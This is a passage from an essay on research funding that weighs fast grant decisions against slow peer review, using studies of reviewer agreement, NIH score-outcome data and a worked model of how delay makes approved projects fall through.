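Some scientists dislike the new science funders from the technology industry, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Quick Grants From Tech Billionaires Aim to Speed Up Science Research* (2023). David Peterson, a sociologist at Purdue University who studies scientific organisations, said some scientists he had talked to saw the donors' methods as another example of the industry's fixation on disruption. Others were frustrated that the donors often didn't understand how different fields work. Peterson thought that shielding scientists from bureaucracy could be useful within limits, but called massive grants to individuals "deeply problematic".

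Very little of this is about speed. The scientists were commenting on technology donors in general, including some who fund research institutes for years at a time, and Peterson's strongest words were about the size of grants and who gets them. His account also doesn't show how many scientists held these views.

Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, made a more useful criticism. He welcomed the experiments but said that efforts to improve science often rest on good intentions "without good evidence" that they work. Nosek sits on the board of the Good Science Project, whose biggest donors are Collison and his brother, so he is not hostile to such funders. His criticism applies to Fast Grants, which never compared its winners with applicants it narrowly rejected.

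Fast funding decisions are also not new. The US National Science Foundation has made rapid grants since 1990 and added a programme for early, exploratory ideas in 2009. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the foundation pays quickly by skipping the usual review by outside experts, and that it caps rapid grants at $200,000 and exploratory grants at $300,000. The caps limit how much money one poor decision can waste.

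### How often reviewers agree

If careful review reliably identified the best proposals, different reviewers should mostly pick the same ones. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They recreated the NIH process because, according to UW–Madison, researchers can't study the records of real reviews. They analysed the ratings and written critiques of 43 reviewers on 25 applications and found no agreement about quality. The outcome of a review seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

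Meetings didn't solve the problem. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, a set of slides by two members of the team (Carnes and Pier, 2017), measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Panel members had persuaded one another, and a different panel would have chosen different winners. This is a good reason for a funder to hesitate before spending two weeks arranging a meeting.

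But the test was unusually hard because it included no hopeless applications for reviewers to agree about. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, every proposal had won NIH money, either at once or after revision. Statisticians who looked at the full range of proposals at two funding agencies found agreement above 0.6. An open call like Lightspeed's also attracts a wide range, which may be one reason Alexander's biologists agreed fairly well.

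Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, used a larger experiment to ask how much extra reviewers help. They had 412 scientists review 48 proposals, about 26 to each proposal. Reliability, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between proposals, was only 0.2 with three reviewers. It would take twelve to reach 0.5. These figures fit a standard formula, in which *r* is the reliability of one reviewer and *k* is the number of reviewers:

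reliability of the average = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* at about 0.077, reliability is 0.2 with three reviewers and 0.5 with twelve. All the proposals in this experiment had eventually won funding, so reliability could be higher in an open call.

The three-reviewer scores were most reliable for the investigator, probably because papers and past grants are easy to count. These reviewers were not working for a fast funder, so relying on an applicant's record is common in slow review too, although haste may make it worse.

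*Why do reviewers disagree* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, September 2026) is a much larger study, using 89,284 of an initial 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single reviewer ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Reviewers assigned to examine an application in depth disagreed about 6% less than ordinary panel members, a difference of 0.03 points on a seven-point scale. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed about 15% more. Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, and experts may disagree because they notice real problems that others miss. Still, the small difference for in-depth review gives little support to the idea that longer study brings people to the same answer.

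Adding reviewers helps more. If one reviewer's reliability is 0.23, the figure for Norway's national research council, the combined reliability is 0.47 for three reviewers and 0.64 for six. If the reviewers' shared opinion tracks real merit and scores follow a bell curve, the average winner's lead over the average applicant grows with the square root of reliability. Three reviewers would then increase that lead by about 43% compared with one, and going from three to six would increase it by another 17%.

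This is a strong argument against letting one person decide, but a weak one against deciding quickly. Three people can read the same application in the same week, as the reviewers at Fast Grants did. The extra readings add expense and work, but they delay the decision only if the funder is short of reviewers or has them read one after another.

A funder also doesn't need the same number of readers for every application. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, two reviewers put an application on the same side of a hypothetical funding line for 81–82% of the weaker applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of the gap arises because the scores below the line covered a much wider range. Australian medical research shows a similar pattern. When researchers allowed for chance differences in panel members' scores, 9% of proposals always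 won funding, 61% never did, and 29% sometimes did. A funder should therefore be able to reject weak applications fairly safely after a quick first reading and send the rest to more readers.

Reviewers at some funders agree more than those at the NIH. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences* cites several estimates of about 0.2 for a single reviewer's reliability, but also one of 0.80. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework*, on a large European scheme, found high agreement both before and after reviewers met. Because agreement varies this much, a funder would do best to measure its own.

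### Whether scores predict results

Reviewers could disagree a great deal and still be right on average. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested this on 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants that the same kind of panel had reviewed in the same year, and controlled for each scientist's publications, past grants, experience and university. A score about ten percentile points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers, 14% fewer patents and 19% fewer papers in the most-cited 1%.

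The best evidence here for careful review is that reviewers noticed something the applicant's record alone did not reveal, and were especially good at telling the very best proposals apart. The second ability matters if most of the value lies in a few grants.

The effect was real but small. Other researchers reanalysed 102,740 of the grants (Lab Manager's figure) and found that a proposal's rank explained only about 1% of the differences in later output. Both findings can be true, because a sample this large can reveal a modest average difference even when individual grants vary enormously. A funder would learn little from a small difference in score between two proposals.

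Li and Agha also found an exception among the roughly 1% of funded grants that NIH staff had chosen despite scores that would normally have ruled them out. These grants did better than their scores predicted. That is mildly encouraging for speculation grants, which also depend on individual judgement. But NIH staff rarely overrode the scores and had already seen them when they did, while a Speculator often decides before any panel has met.

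Neither Pier's team nor Li and Agha measured the effect of speed. Pier's team changed who did the reviewing and kept the procedure the same. Li and Agha compared high and low scores from a single slow system, and only among funded proposals. Even a perfect correlation between scores and results wouldn't show whether the reviewers needed months to produce those scores or only an afternoon. Citations are also a poor measure of success for much AI safety work, such as a training course or a lawsuit.

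A funder could directly test whether faster decisions are worse by randomly assigning applications to a two-week or a four-month review, then following both groups for several years. An easier test would be to have evaluators record a provisional decision after an hour and a final decision at the usual time. If only 5% of decisions changed, the later work could have improved at most those decisions, and the funder could check whether it did.

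### How many projects delay would have to cost

Without such a test, one can at least work out what would have to be true for speed to pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fast review takes half a month and half of the projects it approves are good. A slow review takes four months and 60% are good. Each month of waiting, the same share of the projects falls through. From 100 approvals, the number of good projects that go ahead is:

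- fast: 50 × (1 − monthly loss)^0.5
- slow: 60 × (1 − monthly loss)^4

| Projects that fall through each month | Good projects, fast review | Good projects, slow review |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 60 |
| 2% | 49 | 55 |
| 5% | 49 | 49 |
| 10% | 47 | 39 |
| 20% | 45 | 25 |

The two are equal at a loss of about 5% a month. Above that, the fast funder gets more good projects despite choosing worse.

The answer depends heavily on how long the slow review takes. If it took two months instead of four, the break-even loss would rise to about 11% a month. Two months is roughly the gap between Lightspeed's 14-day option and its main round, so the 14-day option was worth using only if the rate of loss was high or fast decisions were nearly as good as slow ones. The rate could easily be that high for an applicant with two weeks to answer a job offer, but it is probably close to zero for a salaried employee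 planning a side project. A funder could estimate it by asking applicants, at approval, whether the project can still go ahead as planned.

The example also leaves out the money freed when approved projects fall through. At a 10% monthly loss, 34 of the slow funder's 100 approved projects fall through, compared with five of the fast funder's. If each funder can spend the freed money on projects as good as its first choices until 100 go ahead, the slow funder ends up with 60 good projects and the fast funder with 50, whatever the rate of loss. Speed is therefore most valuable when good projects are scarce. In the summer of 2023 money was scarce, and a funder that lost one good project could often have funded another from its waiting list.

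This reply assumes that good and bad projects fall through equally often. But the strongest applicants may have the best alternatives and leave first. Suppose good projects fall through at 15% a month and bad ones at 5%. After four months, only 49% of the slow funder's surviving projects are good. That is almost the same as the fast funder's share, so choosing more carefully has gained the slow funder very little. Good projects could also fall through less often than bad ones, if the people behind them are more determined to wait.

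Harmful projects could reverse the result again. Suppose four of the fast funder's 100 approvals are harmful, against one of the slow funder's, and 10% of all projects fall through each month. The fast funder's lead of eight good projects disappears if each harmful project undoes the work of about 2.6 good ones. A ratio that high is quite possible for a few projects, because a mistake in this field might help someone build a dangerous virus or a more dangerous AI system. It is much less likely for a podcast or $1,500 of computing power, so a funder can safely approve those in an afternoon.
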